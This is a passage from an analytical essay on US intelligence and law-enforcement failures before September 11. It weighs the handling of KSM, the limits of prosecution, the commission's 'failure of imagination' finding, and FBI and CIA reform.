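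The CIA Office of Inspector General also lists earlier reports that linked KSM to plans for flying an aircraft full of explosives into CIA headquarters, training Arab pilots in the United States, and suicide attacks on American buildings, including the White House. These reports seem at odds with the commission's finding that no American official seems to have recorded the fuller version of Murad's story, which included trained pilots and other targets. The list gives no dates or sources, so it does not prove that Murad told the Philippine police about such a plan in 1995. But it suggests that the CIA's files on KSM before September 2001 held more about pilots than the commission's account implies.

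### The officers' reply

Officers from the centre objected to a draft of these findings, often because they thought it relied on hindsight. They wrote that KSM used many aliases, that reports about him were often bad or invented, and that they were pursuing hundreds of known terrorists and thousands of possible ones. They also said no one could have established his importance to al Qaeda before the attacks.

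The CIA Office of Inspector General answered that the bin Laden unit had itself matched the aliases to KSM, and that several units had read the 1998 cables. In 2003 its team asked fourteen of the centre's officers why they had missed the significance of the reports. Three said the centre had known all along that KSM belonged to al Qaeda, while two still said they had seen no evidence of this from before the attacks. These findings also qualify the commission's statement that officials did not recognise KSM's links to bin Laden at the time, since some officials had recognised the links and put them in writing.

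Seventeen of the officers objected to the final report in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* (2005). They argued that it made sense to leave KSM with the Renditions Branch because there was a warrant for his arrest and the FBI considered the case its own. The hundreds of cables had included questions about what he was doing and whom he was meeting, as well as where he was. They also accused the Inspector General of contradicting himself by complaining that the bin Laden unit had too much work and then wanting to give it KSM as well. They wrote that the report did not credibly explain what a better understanding of his role would have changed.

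The Inspector General's team complained that giving one branch the job of arresting KSM should not have stopped everyone else from thinking about him. The charge of contradiction does not address that complaint, because the team had not asked for the bin Laden unit to take over the hunt or claimed that knowing about al Qaeda would have made KSM easier to catch. The officers had a stronger case on resources. They acknowledged that the centre was not satisfied with the amount of strategic analysis it produced, and said that the head of the analytical group had been pressing for more staff. But their reply on KSM does not dispute that there was no finished analysis of him for more than three years.

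This only partly supports the argument against prosecution. The indictment explains why KSM's case was transferred to the Renditions Branch, but the bin Laden unit continued to follow him for well over a year afterwards and wrote several cables about the danger he posed. The indictment had not changed when the unit's attention faded in the middle of 1999. That was when a reorganisation put the unit under new management. Several officers who knew why KSM mattered had moved on, and no written analysis existed to tell their successors. The unit then began telling field stations to send their reports on him to the Renditions Branch instead.

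Like KSM, bin Laden became a fugitive from an American court when a Manhattan grand jury indicted him in June 1998. Yet the CIA had a unit working on him, and the President's daily intelligence briefing carried more than 40 articles related to him between 20 January and 10 September 2001, according to the 9/11 Commission. An indictment evidently need not stop an intelligence agency from studying a man, but it may do so when, as with KSM, there are no analysts dedicated to him and the only people assigned to him are there to arrange his arrest.

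### What the prosecutions achieved

The landmarks plot is the best evidence against the view that prosecution closed the question too early. Investigators looked beyond the men who had handled the van, and within four months of the bombing they had prevented a second attack on New York through Salem, their informant inside Abdel Rahman's circle.

Salem's history shows a drawback of the legal approach, though. The FBI had parted with him in the summer of 1992, partly because he would not record conversations that might require him to testify, so it no longer had him as an informant when Yousef arrived in New York that September. A service interested only in intelligence might have kept Salem on without the recordings. After the bombing, he returned to the FBI and agreed to make them, and the tapes helped to convict Abdel Rahman and send the plotters to prison.

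The courts also imprisoned Yousef for life. He was still pursuing the cargo plan when agents caught him, so his imprisonment prevented some harm, though nobody can say what. But others could still follow his example. The President's briefing for 6 August 2001, which the 9/11 Commission reproduces, noted that bin Laden had implied in television interviews in 1997 and 1998 that his followers would do as Yousef had done and "bring the fighting to America". It also mentioned an uncorroborated 1998 report that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to free Abdel Rahman.

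Andrew McCarthy, who led the prosecution of Abdel Rahman, later became a sharp critic of relying on criminal trials to fight terrorism. In his memoir *Willful Blindness* (2008), he argues that the government treated a war as a series of crimes. In his view, the courts could deal only with the few people whom agents could catch and prosecutors could convict, while the movement behind them grew. McCarthy has also complained that trials give the enemy useful information. By his account, prosecutors in the Abdel Rahman case had to give the defence a list of possible co-conspirators, and the list soon reached bin Laden in Sudan.

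Richard Zabel and James Benjamin, two other former federal prosecutors, defended the courts in *In Pursuit of Justice* (2008), a study for the advocacy group Human Rights First. They reviewed more than a hundred terrorism cases and found that ordinary courts could convict dangerous people while protecting most secrets. But they did not regard prosecution as a complete answer to terrorism, which puts them closer to McCarthy on that point than the titles suggest. McCarthy's complaint about the list supports guarding evidence more carefully. His point about numbers is more serious, because no improvement in trial procedure would have brought KSM to trial while he was in Afghanistan.

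Officials also kept considering the threat of another attack during the prosecutions. In July 1995, while Yousef awaited trial and Abdel Rahman was on trial, the intelligence agencies issued a national estimate that warned of further attacks inside the United States.

### Grand jury secrecy

A more specific complaint is that grand jury secrecy rules kept evidence from the 1993 bombing away from the CIA. Federal prosecutors gather evidence and seek charges through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in private, and court rules forbid them to disclose what happens there. The argument is that if the bombing evidence passed through a grand jury, intelligence analysts could not see it and so could not have drawn the right lessons from it.

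The rule was narrower than that. According to the 9/11 Commission, it covered only the small fraction of information that prosecutors had actually presented to a grand jury, and even then it had exceptions. Prosecutors and agents nevertheless cited it as a reason not to share, and FBI field offices read it so broadly that it could apply to much of what an investigation turned up. The obstacle was real, but it owed more to habit than to law. (It was also separate from the wall, which restricted the flow of intelligence in the other direction, towards prosecutors.)

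Secrecy could have delayed the CIA's analysts in 1993, but it is a poor explanation for the years that followed. Prosecutors laid out the case against Salameh and the others in open court, and anyone at the CIA could have read the record after March 1994. The evidence from Manila came from the Philippine police, who were not bound by American grand jury secrecy. The CIA knew of Murad's idea of crashing an aircraft into its headquarters, and the CIA Office of Inspector General describes what the agency learned of the plot as a compelling factor in making KSM a high priority. The indictment of KSM stayed under seal until 1998, but the CIA was already helping the FBI look for him. In his case the CIA had the important facts but did not analyse them.

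### The military case against KSM

The United States later put intelligence before prosecution in KSM's case. After his capture in March 2003, the CIA held and interrogated him in secret prisons before he was moved to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in 2006. Military prosecutors charged him in 2008 and again in 2011, according to Hsu's Washington Post report, *U.S. can revoke plea deal for accused 9/11 plotter, appeals court rules*. He has still not stood trial, more than 23 years after his capture.

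On 31 July 2024 the official in charge of the military court approved agreements under which KSM and two co-defendants would admit all the charges, serve life in prison, and answer questions from survivors and the families of the dead. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cancelled the agreements two days later. A federal appeals court upheld his decision two to one in July 2025, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the defendants' appeal, as CBS News' *Supreme Court turns away appeal from alleged 9/11 mastermind Khalid Sheikh Mohammed* reports.

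The death penalty is therefore possible again, and the trial is provisionally set to start on 5 June 2028. Steve Vladeck, a law professor who had supported the appeal, called that date "entirely unrealistic" in Scripps News' *Supreme Court backs Pentagon decision to throw out plea deals*.

Much of the delay comes from what the CIA did to its prisoners. According to IBTimes UK's *Supreme Court Blocks 9/11 Plea Deal Revival*, a military judge has barred prosecutors from using KSM's alleged 2007 confession to the FBI because his earlier treatment in CIA custody had tainted it. Judge Duffy had allowed Murad's confession to the FBI despite his claim of torture, but Murad was in FBI custody within about three months of his arrest, while KSM spent more than three years in CIA custody before his alleged confession.

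Yousef received a life sentence less than three years after his capture, and the ordinary courts have been far faster than military commissions at reaching final outcomes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because torture would have damaged a civilian prosecution as well. It still matters for the argument about 1993, because critics of prosecution sometimes imply that the government would have taken the threat more seriously if it had used military justice. Like a civilian court, a military commission tries named men for past acts, so if the government had sent Salameh and Yousef to one in the 1990s, somebody would still have had to study the people who were not on trial.

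### Prosecuting and doing little else

The legal process took the lead after 1993 partly because presidents and Congress gave it that role. FBI agents told the 9/11 Commission that they and the Justice Department had no cruise missiles, and that they "declare war by indicting someone". It is somewhat unfair to blame prosecutors for treating terrorism as a criminal matter, since they could act only once they had a suspect, a plot or an attack, and in the bombing case they had all three.

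Other agencies at first mostly helped with the same task. In the days after the explosion, the Counterterrorist Center searched its files and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, searched its databases for clues to the culprits. Officials also made at least one effort to learn from how the bombers had operated. In 1993 the head of the immigration service gave the State Department money to computerise its list of suspected terrorists, and by 1998 border officers had used the list to turn away 97 people. The commission thought a trial could not supply this kind of general lesson about methods of entry, but officials drew it while the trials were going on.

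The government therefore did more than prosecute, but it had no group with access to the case files and a duty to ask who remained free, what they had already attempted and how they might try again. Creating such a group would not have required prosecutors to drop a charge or delay a trial. The prosecutions contributed to this failure mainly by making the work look less urgent. The omission was easy to overlook in KSM's case because his name appeared on an indictment, on a reward notice and in hundreds of cables, each of which gave the impression that somebody was dealing with him.

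## The view that officials failed to imagine the attack

Officials would have needed some imagination to work out how the 1993 bombers' associates might try again. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report that judges the government's performance, lists four kinds of failure: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The failure of imagination became the best known. The Center Square, an American news service, still used "a failure of imagination" as the heading for the report's central finding in a 2026 article for the 25th anniversary of the attacks.

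The commissioners used the phrase to make two criticisms. Officials knew that bin Laden was dangerous but did not grasp how many people he might kill, or how soon. The government also had no routine for working out how an enemy might carry out a new kind of attack and what signs would reveal it. The commissioners did not mean that nobody in the government had thought of terrorists flying an airliner into a building, since they described the work of several officials who had in the same chapter.

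### How many deaths officials expected

By 1995, analysts had a good idea of the scale of the threat. In July of that year the intelligence agencies issued *The Foreign Terrorist Threat in the United States*, a National Intelligence Estimate, which is their most formal kind of joint judgement. Analysts wrote in it that the 1993 bombers had wanted to kill many people, not to achieve a traditional political goal. According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, they also thought the bombing had "probably crossed a threshold for more large-scale terrorist attacks". They listed vulnerable targets including the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation. They saw the greatest danger in loose, temporary groups that lacked a strong organisation but had access to training camps and safe havens around the world, a description that closely fits Yousef and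 his helpers.

The agencies updated the estimate in April 1997. By then they had learned that bin Laden led his own group, with its own targets and commanders, but the six-page update left this out and did not mention al Qaeda. It had three sentences about him, one of which called him a "terrorist financier". It did record his claims that he had religious authority to attack American targets anywhere and that he had discussed attacks inside the United States.

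No further estimate on terrorism appeared before September 11. The CIA Office of Inspector General attributed this partly to a 1989 decision by the director of central intelligence to move responsibility for terrorism from the National Intelligence Council to the Counterterrorist Center. The council still had to write estimates on terrorism, but it no longer had anyone who worked mainly on the subject. No policymaker asked for a new estimate, and the council did not start one until mid-2001. George Tenet, who was director at the time of the attacks, replied that after 1997 the President and his senior advisers were so deeply involved in counterterrorism that another estimate would have added little. He conceded that one would have helped the incoming Bush administration.

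Clinton, Bush and their advisers likewise told the 9/11 Commission that they had understood the danger. The commissioners were not convinced, because the government had done so little about it. They judged that even the modest effort to contain Serbia in the late 1990s was orders of magnitude larger than the effort against al Qaeda.

The smaller effort looked reasonable because al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before September 11, including those who died in the embassy bombings and on the USS *Cole*. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House under both presidents, described the resulting disagreement in a note to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on 4 September 2001. He wrote that some officials in effect treated al Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about twenty Americans every 18 to 24 months, in which case existing policy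 might be enough. Others saw it as the leading edge of a much larger radical movement. Clarke held the second view, but even he asked Rice to picture the day after an attack that had killed hundreds of Americans, not thousands.

This measure of the threat was based on the number of people al Qaeda had killed and left out those its associates had tried to kill. Yousef had meant to bring down both towers and later to destroy a dozen airliners, and investigators had known about both plans since early 1995. An official who counted those attempts would have had to consider thousands of deaths. Clarke had a reason to leave the plots out of an argument about al Qaeda, because neither was al Qaeda's. But KSM had a part in both, and CIA officers had reports in 1998 that he had joined bin Laden.

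When officials thought about attacks that could kill thousands, they usually had unconventional weapons in mind. Paul Pillar, who headed analysis at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999, understood the warnings about catastrophic terrorism to mean chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and he thought even that danger was overstated. In a book published in 2001, he argued that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, since they were not typical of the terrorism the United States was likely to face. He was right about what was typical, but a policy built around typical attacks leaves out the rare one that kills more people than all the others combined. The 1993 bombers had attempted such an attack with a fertiliser bomb in a rented van.

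Officials also expected the next attack to come abroad. The CIA Office of Inspector General reviewed 30 reports by the Counterterrorist Center's analysts and found that only four named the United States as a target, two of them in passing. A report from late 1998 listed 13 countries and six wider regions before the United States. The Inspector General's team blamed no one for this, because most of the incoming intelligence pointed to targets overseas. But it thought the analysts should have mentioned the United States more often, partly because of the 1993 bombing.

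### Four steps against a surprise attack

The commission's second complaint, about method, is more practical. After the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American intelligence agencies spent decades developing ways to avoid another surprise, mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Practitioners described these methods to the 9/11 Commission in different terms, but nearly all of them had four steps in common:

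1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify the telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
4. Build defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

The commissioners then applied the steps to the use of aircraft as weapons. The first step is red-team analysis, which means planning the attack as the enemy would. Terrorists had often used suicide drivers in truck bombs, so using an aircraft instead of a truck was a small change. The difficulty for the attackers is finding someone to fly it. Hijackers can force an airline pilot to fly to another city, but a pilot who is told to fly into a building has nothing to gain by obeying. The hijackers who seized an Air France jet in December 1994 may have wanted to crash it into the Eiffel Tower, but they depended on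 the airline's crew to fly it. The French authorities tricked them into landing and killed them.

The attackers therefore need a pilot who can fly a large jet and is willing to die. No terrorist group had used such a pilot before September 11, and the commissioners believed a red team would soon have identified finding one as the main constraint.

The warning sign, then, is a suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets or trying to buy an advanced flight simulator. American investigators already knew of one possible example, Murad, the pilot who had talked of crashing a plane into CIA headquarters. The third step, collection, would have meant telling the FBI's field offices and the CIA's stations abroad to report such people, but the Counterterrorist Center did not propose requiring this. When FBI agents did report suspicious flight students in Arizona and Minnesota in the summer of 2001,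 the officials responsible for warning were not looking for that kind of information.

For the last step, the commission suggested larger no-fly lists, searches of passengers flagged by the airlines' screening system, air marshals on domestic flights, stronger cockpit doors and new training for crews. The existing training would have helped suicide hijackers. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4*, airlines taught crews to delay and, if necessary, accommodate hijackers, because experience had shown that long hijackings usually ended peacefully. The training assumed that hijackers had demands to negotiate and that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". The commission's staff concluded that the training offered no defence against the tactics used on September 11.

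This example is the most useful part of the commission's argument, because it turns a vague fault into specific tasks that an office could have done. But the commissioners knew with hindsight which weapon al Qaeda would choose, and so which sign to look for. An analyst in 1999 would have had to repeat the exercise for truck bombs, boats, poison gas and much else, each with its own signs.

The procedure allows for this by concentrating on the most dangerous possibilities, and there was good reason to count aircraft among them. The 1995 estimate had named civil aviation as a weak point, and Yousef's last known plan was an attack on airliners. Flight training by itself, however, is weak evidence of a plot. Many foreigners learn to fly in the United States for ordinary reasons, and when FBI agents visited Murad's flight schools in 1995, they found no other plotters. The training would have been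 much stronger evidence if the student's name was already in the files.

The agencies still knew how to use these warning methods and applied them to al Qaeda's interest in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In 1992 a study for Robert Gates, then the director of central intelligence, recommended giving more weight to the official responsible for warning, but the idea made little progress under his successors. The Counterterrorist Center took over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks, and the commission found no evidence that it had regularly used the methods against terrorism that did not involve such weapons.

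### The officials who did imagine it

The obvious objection to this view is that people in several parts of the government had thought of such an attack, including at the FAA, which was responsible for airline security. In August 1999 the FAA's intelligence office summarised what it knew about bin Laden and hijacking in a paper whose few main scenarios included a "suicide hijacking operation". The analysts judged this unlikely and called it "an option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to negotiate the release of Omar Abdel Rahman and other prisoners.

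The FAA had considered the idea before then. The Smoking Gun's *FAA Warned Of Al Qaeda Hijack In 1998* reproduces part of a commission staff report on a 1998 warning that al Qaeda might try to hijack a commercial jet and "slam it into a U.S. landmark". Government reviewers blacked out the passage when they first released the staff report in January 2005, but the National Archives received a version with fewer deletions that September.

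FAA officials were still discussing suicide hijacking in 2001. A press account of the staff report, quoted on the blog This Modern World, describes classified briefings for security officials at 19 of the country's busiest airports and quotes an FAA warning that if hijackers wanted to die in a spectacular explosion, "a domestic hijacking would probably be preferable". The same year, about two years after bin Laden approved the planes operation, the FAA sent airlines and airports a CD-ROM that mentioned suicide hijacking but added, "fortunately, we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

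The FAA's analysts had thought of the right method but misjudged the motive, assuming that hijackers would want to exchange their hostages for something, as most hijackers had. They had some evidence that bin Laden would too. The 9/11 Commission recounts that a briefing for President Clinton in December 1998 described a plan to hijack an aircraft and free Abdel Rahman, and that further reports of a hostage plot in May 2001 led the FAA to warn airlines of a hijacking to free prisoners.

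The earlier plots did not seem designed for bargaining. Yousef's group made its demands in 1993 only after the bomb had exploded, and the Bojinka plan left no opportunity to negotiate over the passengers. The 1995 estimate had drawn the same conclusion about the World Trade Center bombing. If the FAA's analysts had based their view of the motive on these cases rather than on older hijackings, they would have had less reason to call suicide a last resort. The 9/11 Commission thought intelligence analysts could have helped the FAA understand what sort of dialogue al Qaeda wanted, but the CIA wrote no assessment of possible hijackings.

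Clarke had worried about aircraft since at least the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta. After the Defense Department declined to contribute to air defences for the Games, he tried to arrange them with resources from the Treasury. In 1998 he ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet, a small business jet, on the ground in Atlanta, filled it with explosives and flew it towards a target in Washington. He asked officials from the Pentagon, the FAA and the Secret Service what they could do. The Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need the President's authority to shoot, and that no procedure existed for getting it. The exercise ended without a clear solution.

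Karl Weick, an American psychologist who studied organisations, noticed that Clarke's scenario involved an aircraft carrying explosives, whereas on September 11 the aircraft themselves were the explosives. Guarding small airfields and watching for people buying bomb materials could help stop an attack with a business jet full of explosives. But an airliner already carries enough fuel to make a bomb unnecessary, so the defence has to start with the passengers and the cockpit door.

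At least one official, a trial attorney at the Justice Department, recognised how much damage an airliner could do. In March 2000 he wrote a 34-page memorandum, apparently on his own initiative, on when the government could lawfully shoot down an aircraft over the United States. According to the 9/11 Commission's notes, he argued that a fuelled Boeing 747 "must be considered capable of destroying virtually any building located anywhere in the world". The commission mentions no action that followed from this estimate.

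Military planners had also considered the danger. The North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the airspace of the United States and Canada, had developed exercises against aircraft used as weapons. Planners of a 2001 exercise called Positive Force discussed a scenario in which a hijacked airliner from overseas would crash into the Pentagon, but dropped it as unrealistic and a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea. In all these scenarios the aircraft came from abroad, which would give the military time to identify the target and send up fighters.

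An FAA security official made a similar assumption about the World Trade Center. In August 1998 the agencies received a report that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the towers. The official considered this improbable because Libya's aircraft could not fly that far and had to stay within restricted airspace. This was reasonable for a plane flown from Libya, but it did not rule out an airliner hijacked on a flight from Boston, as happened in 2001. Investigators could not corroborate the report and came to doubt its source, and the FAA closed the file in September 1999.

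Many people had thought of the attack, but some of the evidence for this is thin. The Joint Inquiry cited twelve intelligence reports about the use of aircraft as weapons. The CIA Office of Inspector General accepted only eight as solid examples, two of which concerned hostile states rather than terrorists. The reports were varied and spread over seven years. The office still agreed with the Joint Inquiry that nobody had brought them together in an assessment.

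The 9/11 Commission answers the objection by saying that the methods for avoiding surprise attack had not failed, because "they were not really tried". This is persuasive, since in each case somebody took the first step, but nobody went on to ask what the attackers would need or told anyone to watch for it. But the answer also changes the charge from a lack of imagination to a lack of follow-up, because people had written the scenarios down and nobody had the job of acting on them.

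### One theory among thousands

Clarke doubted that a warning about suicide hijacking would have helped. He testified to the commission that it would have been one speculative theory among many, because warnings about al Qaeda and other terrorists numbered in the tens of thousands and probably hundreds of thousands. He attributed his own concern about aircraft more to Tom Clancy's thrillers than to anything the intelligence agencies had sent him. The FAA had the same problem on a smaller scale. It received at least 52 warnings and pieces of intelligence about al Qaeda between April and September 2001, but none were specific enough to prompt particular precautions, according to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005).

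This is a good argument against sending more warnings, but a weaker one against the four steps. A busy official learns very little from another report that terrorists might hijack an aircraft, but if he reads an analysis showing that the attackers must first find a pilot, he knows what to look for and has a reason to notice one report among thousands.

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal scholar, made a broader objection in a 2004 newspaper article, "The 9/11 Report: A Dissent", and then in a 2005 book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*. *U.S. Intelligence Organization and Policy*, a 2008 review of his work on the subject, explains his reasoning. An attacker chooses the time, place and weapon, and a country cannot be strong everywhere. People readily believe that something may happen again, but they find it hard to plan seriously for something that has never happened. Colleagues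 tend to drift towards the same opinion, and anyone who raises a false alarm loses credibility. After an attack, the correct reading of the evidence looks obvious, although perhaps no one could realistically have reached it beforehand.

*Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) quotes Posner's conclusion that a surprise attack is more likely to succeed when the attacker is weak and success looks improbable. The victim discounts such an attack, and a weak enemy has far more improbable attacks to choose from than a strong enemy has probable ones. Posner therefore thought the commission's plan to centralise intelligence was unsound. He preferred to have several competing agencies examine the same information separately.

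The record of the 1990s supports his point that people readily prepare for a repetition. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, a commission under Vice President Al Gore studied aviation security. It concentrated on bombs in aircraft, the method of the Bojinka plot, and criticised the lax screening of passengers, but did not mention suicide hijackings. According to the 9/11 Commission, Clarke warned Rice in March 2001 that terrorists might explode a truck bomb outside the White House. These were sensible precautions against methods that Yousef had already used.

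Posner is less convincing on the range of possible attacks. Weak enemies in general can do almost anything, but by 1995 American investigators knew that Yousef's group wanted to kill people in very large numbers, had attacked the World Trade Center and had gone on to target airliners. That record did not reveal the plan, but it left fewer possibilities than Posner's argument requires. The September 11 attacks were also less new than he suggests. Terrorists had hijacked airliners and carried out suicide attacks with vehicles many times, and al Qaeda added the use of its own pilots.

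Weick thought organisations could do better at this. He compared the government's failure with NASA's before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. Pieces of insulating foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and NASA's managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Weick told Diane Coutu of the *Harvard Business Review* that nuclear power stations had a better habit. Serious accidents there are too rare for operators to learn much from them directly, so operators pay close attention to small surprises, such as an automatic system that does not respond as expected, in case these signal a larger problem.

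By that standard, a bomb that had exploded beneath the World Trade Center without toppling it deserved years of study, however well the trials went. But attackers can change their methods, whereas engineers who understand a faulty valve can expect the next one to fail in much the same way. KSM had also studied the 1993 bombing and decided to stop relying on explosives, so officials who studied only how the van bomb had worked would have prepared for the wrong kind of attack. They also had to consider what someone who still wanted to destroy the towers would conclude from its failure.

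### What the phrase covers up

Richard Falkenrath, a former deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, reviewed the 9/11 Commission's report in the winter of 2004–05. He praised its history but objected that its discussion of the four failures did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks or identify which officials were responsible. The Center Square made a similar point in 2026, noting that the report had blamed the federal government as a whole.

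The objection about responsibility applies especially to imagination, because nobody can be held to account for an idea that did not occur to them. But the commission's own evidence shows that the Counterterrorist Center, whose job was to warn of terrorist attacks, did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The FAA responded to specific, credible threats but did not examine how well its defences would work against suicide hijackers. Nobody wrote a new national estimate for four years. Particular offices could have done this work with the people and information they had, and calling the omissions a failure of imagination makes it sound as if the offices lacked talent.

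The phrase "failure of imagination" better describes how officials misjudged the scale of the threat. Even Clarke, who had spent years trying to alarm his colleagues, did not write of thousands of deaths, and no procedure would have corrected him unless someone had first reviewed what Yousef had tried to do. The phrase also fits the FAA's assumption that hijackers would want to negotiate. In both cases, the evidence that might have changed officials' minds came from the 1993 bombing and the foiled Bojinka plot, which the government had treated mainly as criminal cases.

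Cost also helps to explain why so few of the scenarios led to action. The 9/11 Commission accepted that it would have been hard to win support for an expensive change in air defence before anyone had carried out a suicide hijacking. Locked cockpit doors and new crew training would have cost less, but the airlines and the FAA would still have needed a reason to act. They might have had one if top officials had decided that al Qaeda was a first-order threat. Clarke asked for that decision in January 2001, five days after Bush took office, and was still asking for it a week before the attacks.

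## The view that the agencies could not change quickly enough

In December 1998, four months after the embassy bombings, George Tenet wrote a memorandum declaring war on bin Laden. He wanted "no resources or people spared" in the CIA or in any other intelligence agency. The FBI apparently never received the memorandum. On September 11, the Counterterrorist Center had only five analysts assigned to bin Laden.

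In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart attributes the country's vulnerability mainly to this gap between what officials knew and what their agencies did. By her account, many people understood the threat in the years after 1993. President Clinton mentioned terrorism in every State of the Union address from 1994, and the FBI made it a top priority in 1998. But the CIA still worked much as it had against the Soviet Union, and the FBI much as it had against bank robbers.

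### Counting the missed reforms

Tenet and Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI from 1993 to 2001, defended themselves after the attacks with long lists of new units, courses and overseas offices. Zegart accepts that these changes happened and that direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled in the 1990s, but she argues that an agency can change every year and still fall behind. She defines adaptation as large changes that keep pace with changes in the outside world.

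To test this without relying on hindsight, she collected the recommendations that reformers had made before the attacks. Twelve major unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism appeared between 1991 and 2001. Between them they contained 514 recommendations, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies, including the FBI. She then traced what became of the 340:

| Outcome by September 11 | Recommendations |
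|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 |
| Partly implemented | 30 |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 |
| No action | 268 |

More than four-fifths of the 340 recommendations made before September 11 dealt with the same four problems: poor coordination between agencies, unclear priorities, too few human sources, and weaknesses in staffing and information sharing. The inquiries after the attacks found the same problems.

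Zegart acknowledges that governments sometimes set up commissions to avoid acting, and that a few of the reforms she counts as implemented only called for more study. Her count also gives minor and major proposals the same weight. Only 49 of the 340 proposals came from the four studies that were mainly about terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and another 54 came from a plan the FBI wrote for itself. Fifty-nine appeared in reports from 1999 or later, which left little time to act on them. The figures are good evidence that reform was slow, but they cannot show that the missing reforms would have stopped the attacks.

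She attributes the slowness to three lasting obstacles. People in any organisation become attached to their routines, politicians and officials gain little from reforming agencies, and the American system of divided powers gives opponents many chances to block a new law.

Her second count is of opportunities to disrupt the September 11 plot, eleven at the CIA and twelve at the FBI. The agencies missed all 23, and she argues that a record this poor had a more basic cause than bad luck. But nobody stops a plot that succeeds, so a list of opportunities to disrupt one will always show complete failure. The opportunities were also not independent, since eight of the CIA's eleven concerned the same two hijackers. The individual cases are better evidence than the total, and many of them stemmed from how the FBI worked.

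### What became of Freeh's aim

In his first budget request to Congress after the World Trade Center bombing, Freeh wrote that "merely solving this type of crime is not enough", and that the FBI also had to thwart terrorism before it happened. Within about a year of the explosion, he had identified the weakness of handling terrorism as a criminal case. But in April 1994 he told a Senate subcommittee that crime in the United States was a disaster. In March 1995 he promised the House 246 new agents for priorities such as violent crime, drugs and organised crime, and did not mention terrorism.

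Freeh also believed that the field offices should do most of the FBI's work, so he cut the headquarters staff and gave their heads more independence. According to the 9/11 Commission, he did not impose his views about terrorism on the field offices. Most of them put few resources into counterterrorism, and some spent money meant for it on other things.

The FBI measured performance by arrests, indictments, prosecutions and convictions, which discouraged agents from pursuing intelligence investigations. Such an investigation could take years and produce none of these results, even if it helped prevent an attack. Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, said that for this reason colleagues regarded counterterrorism and counterintelligence as the FBI's "bastard step children."

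Another rule kept what the FBI had learned in one office. To avoid duplicated work, the FBI gave one field office, called the office of origin, control of an entire investigation. New York had secured bin Laden's indictment before the embassy bombings, so it became the office of origin for every bin Laden case, including those bombings and the attack on the *Cole*. Other offices were reluctant to spend time on cases they did not control and would get no credit for. When Richard Clarke visited several of them in 2000 and asked what they were doing about al Qaeda, he got "blank looks". New York had also led the investigation of the 1993 bombing, so the agents who had learned the most from it worked there, while the hijackers lived and trained elsewhere.

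Robert Bryant, Freeh's deputy, tried to change the FBI with a five-year plan in May 1998. The plan put terrorism and other national security threats above ordinary crime for the first time. It also called for trained intelligence staff, better computers and a shift from solving crimes to preventing them. In November 1999 the FBI set up a separate Counterterrorism Division and another for analysts.

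But the FBI moved few people into counterterrorism after the plan. Its counterterrorism budget had tripled in the mid-1990s, before the plan, and stayed roughly level from 1998 to 2001. In 2000 the FBI still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on counterterrorism. Some officials told the 9/11 Commission that the FBI's leaders were unwilling to take agents away from other work, while others blamed Congress and the White House budget office for not understanding what the FBI needed. The complaint about Congress is weak, at least where money is concerned, because Zegart found that Congress gave the FBI more for counterterrorism than the President had requested in five of the seven fiscal years from 1995 to 2001.

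Managers saw the analysts as support staff for individual cases, and some analysts answered telephones and emptied the rubbish. Many records were on paper, and agents could not search the case files for a phrase such as "flight training school". An analyst who wanted information often had to know someone on the squad that held it.

Before September 11, the FBI had never completed an assessment of the overall terrorist threat to the United States. Such an assessment could have compared the World Trade Center bombing with the Bojinka plot, which the separate trials had not done. Staff submitted a draft in September 2001, but Zegart reports that it was too poor to be useful.

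Dale Watson, the first head of the Counterterrorism Division, began another programme in 2000 to bring all 56 field offices up to their "maximum feasible capacity" by 2005. According to the 9/11 Commission, he told Robert Mueller, the new director, in September 2001 that almost every office was below that level. Zegart says that all 56 failed. Watson had recognised the problem, but even on schedule his programme would have finished about four years after the attacks.

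### The wall

The FBI could ask for two kinds of search warrant. Agents seeking a criminal warrant had to show probable cause that someone had committed a crime. For an intelligence warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), they had to show that the target was an agent of a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. Courts read the act as allowing these searches only if their main purpose was gathering foreign intelligence. Otherwise prosecutors could have used intelligence warrants to get around the stricter rules for criminal cases.

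For years, agents shared what they found with prosecutors informally. In 1994 the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. Agents and prosecutors consulted each other so often in that case that lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review feared a judge might find that the agents and prosecutors had misused the intelligence warrants. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued written procedures that required the FBI to pass relevant intelligence to prosecutors and set out how it should do so.

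Officials soon applied them much more strictly than Reno had written them. The 9/11 Commission describes how the misreading grew:

- The Office of Intelligence Policy and Review made itself the only channel to prosecutors, which the procedures did not require. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to court if the FBI went around it.
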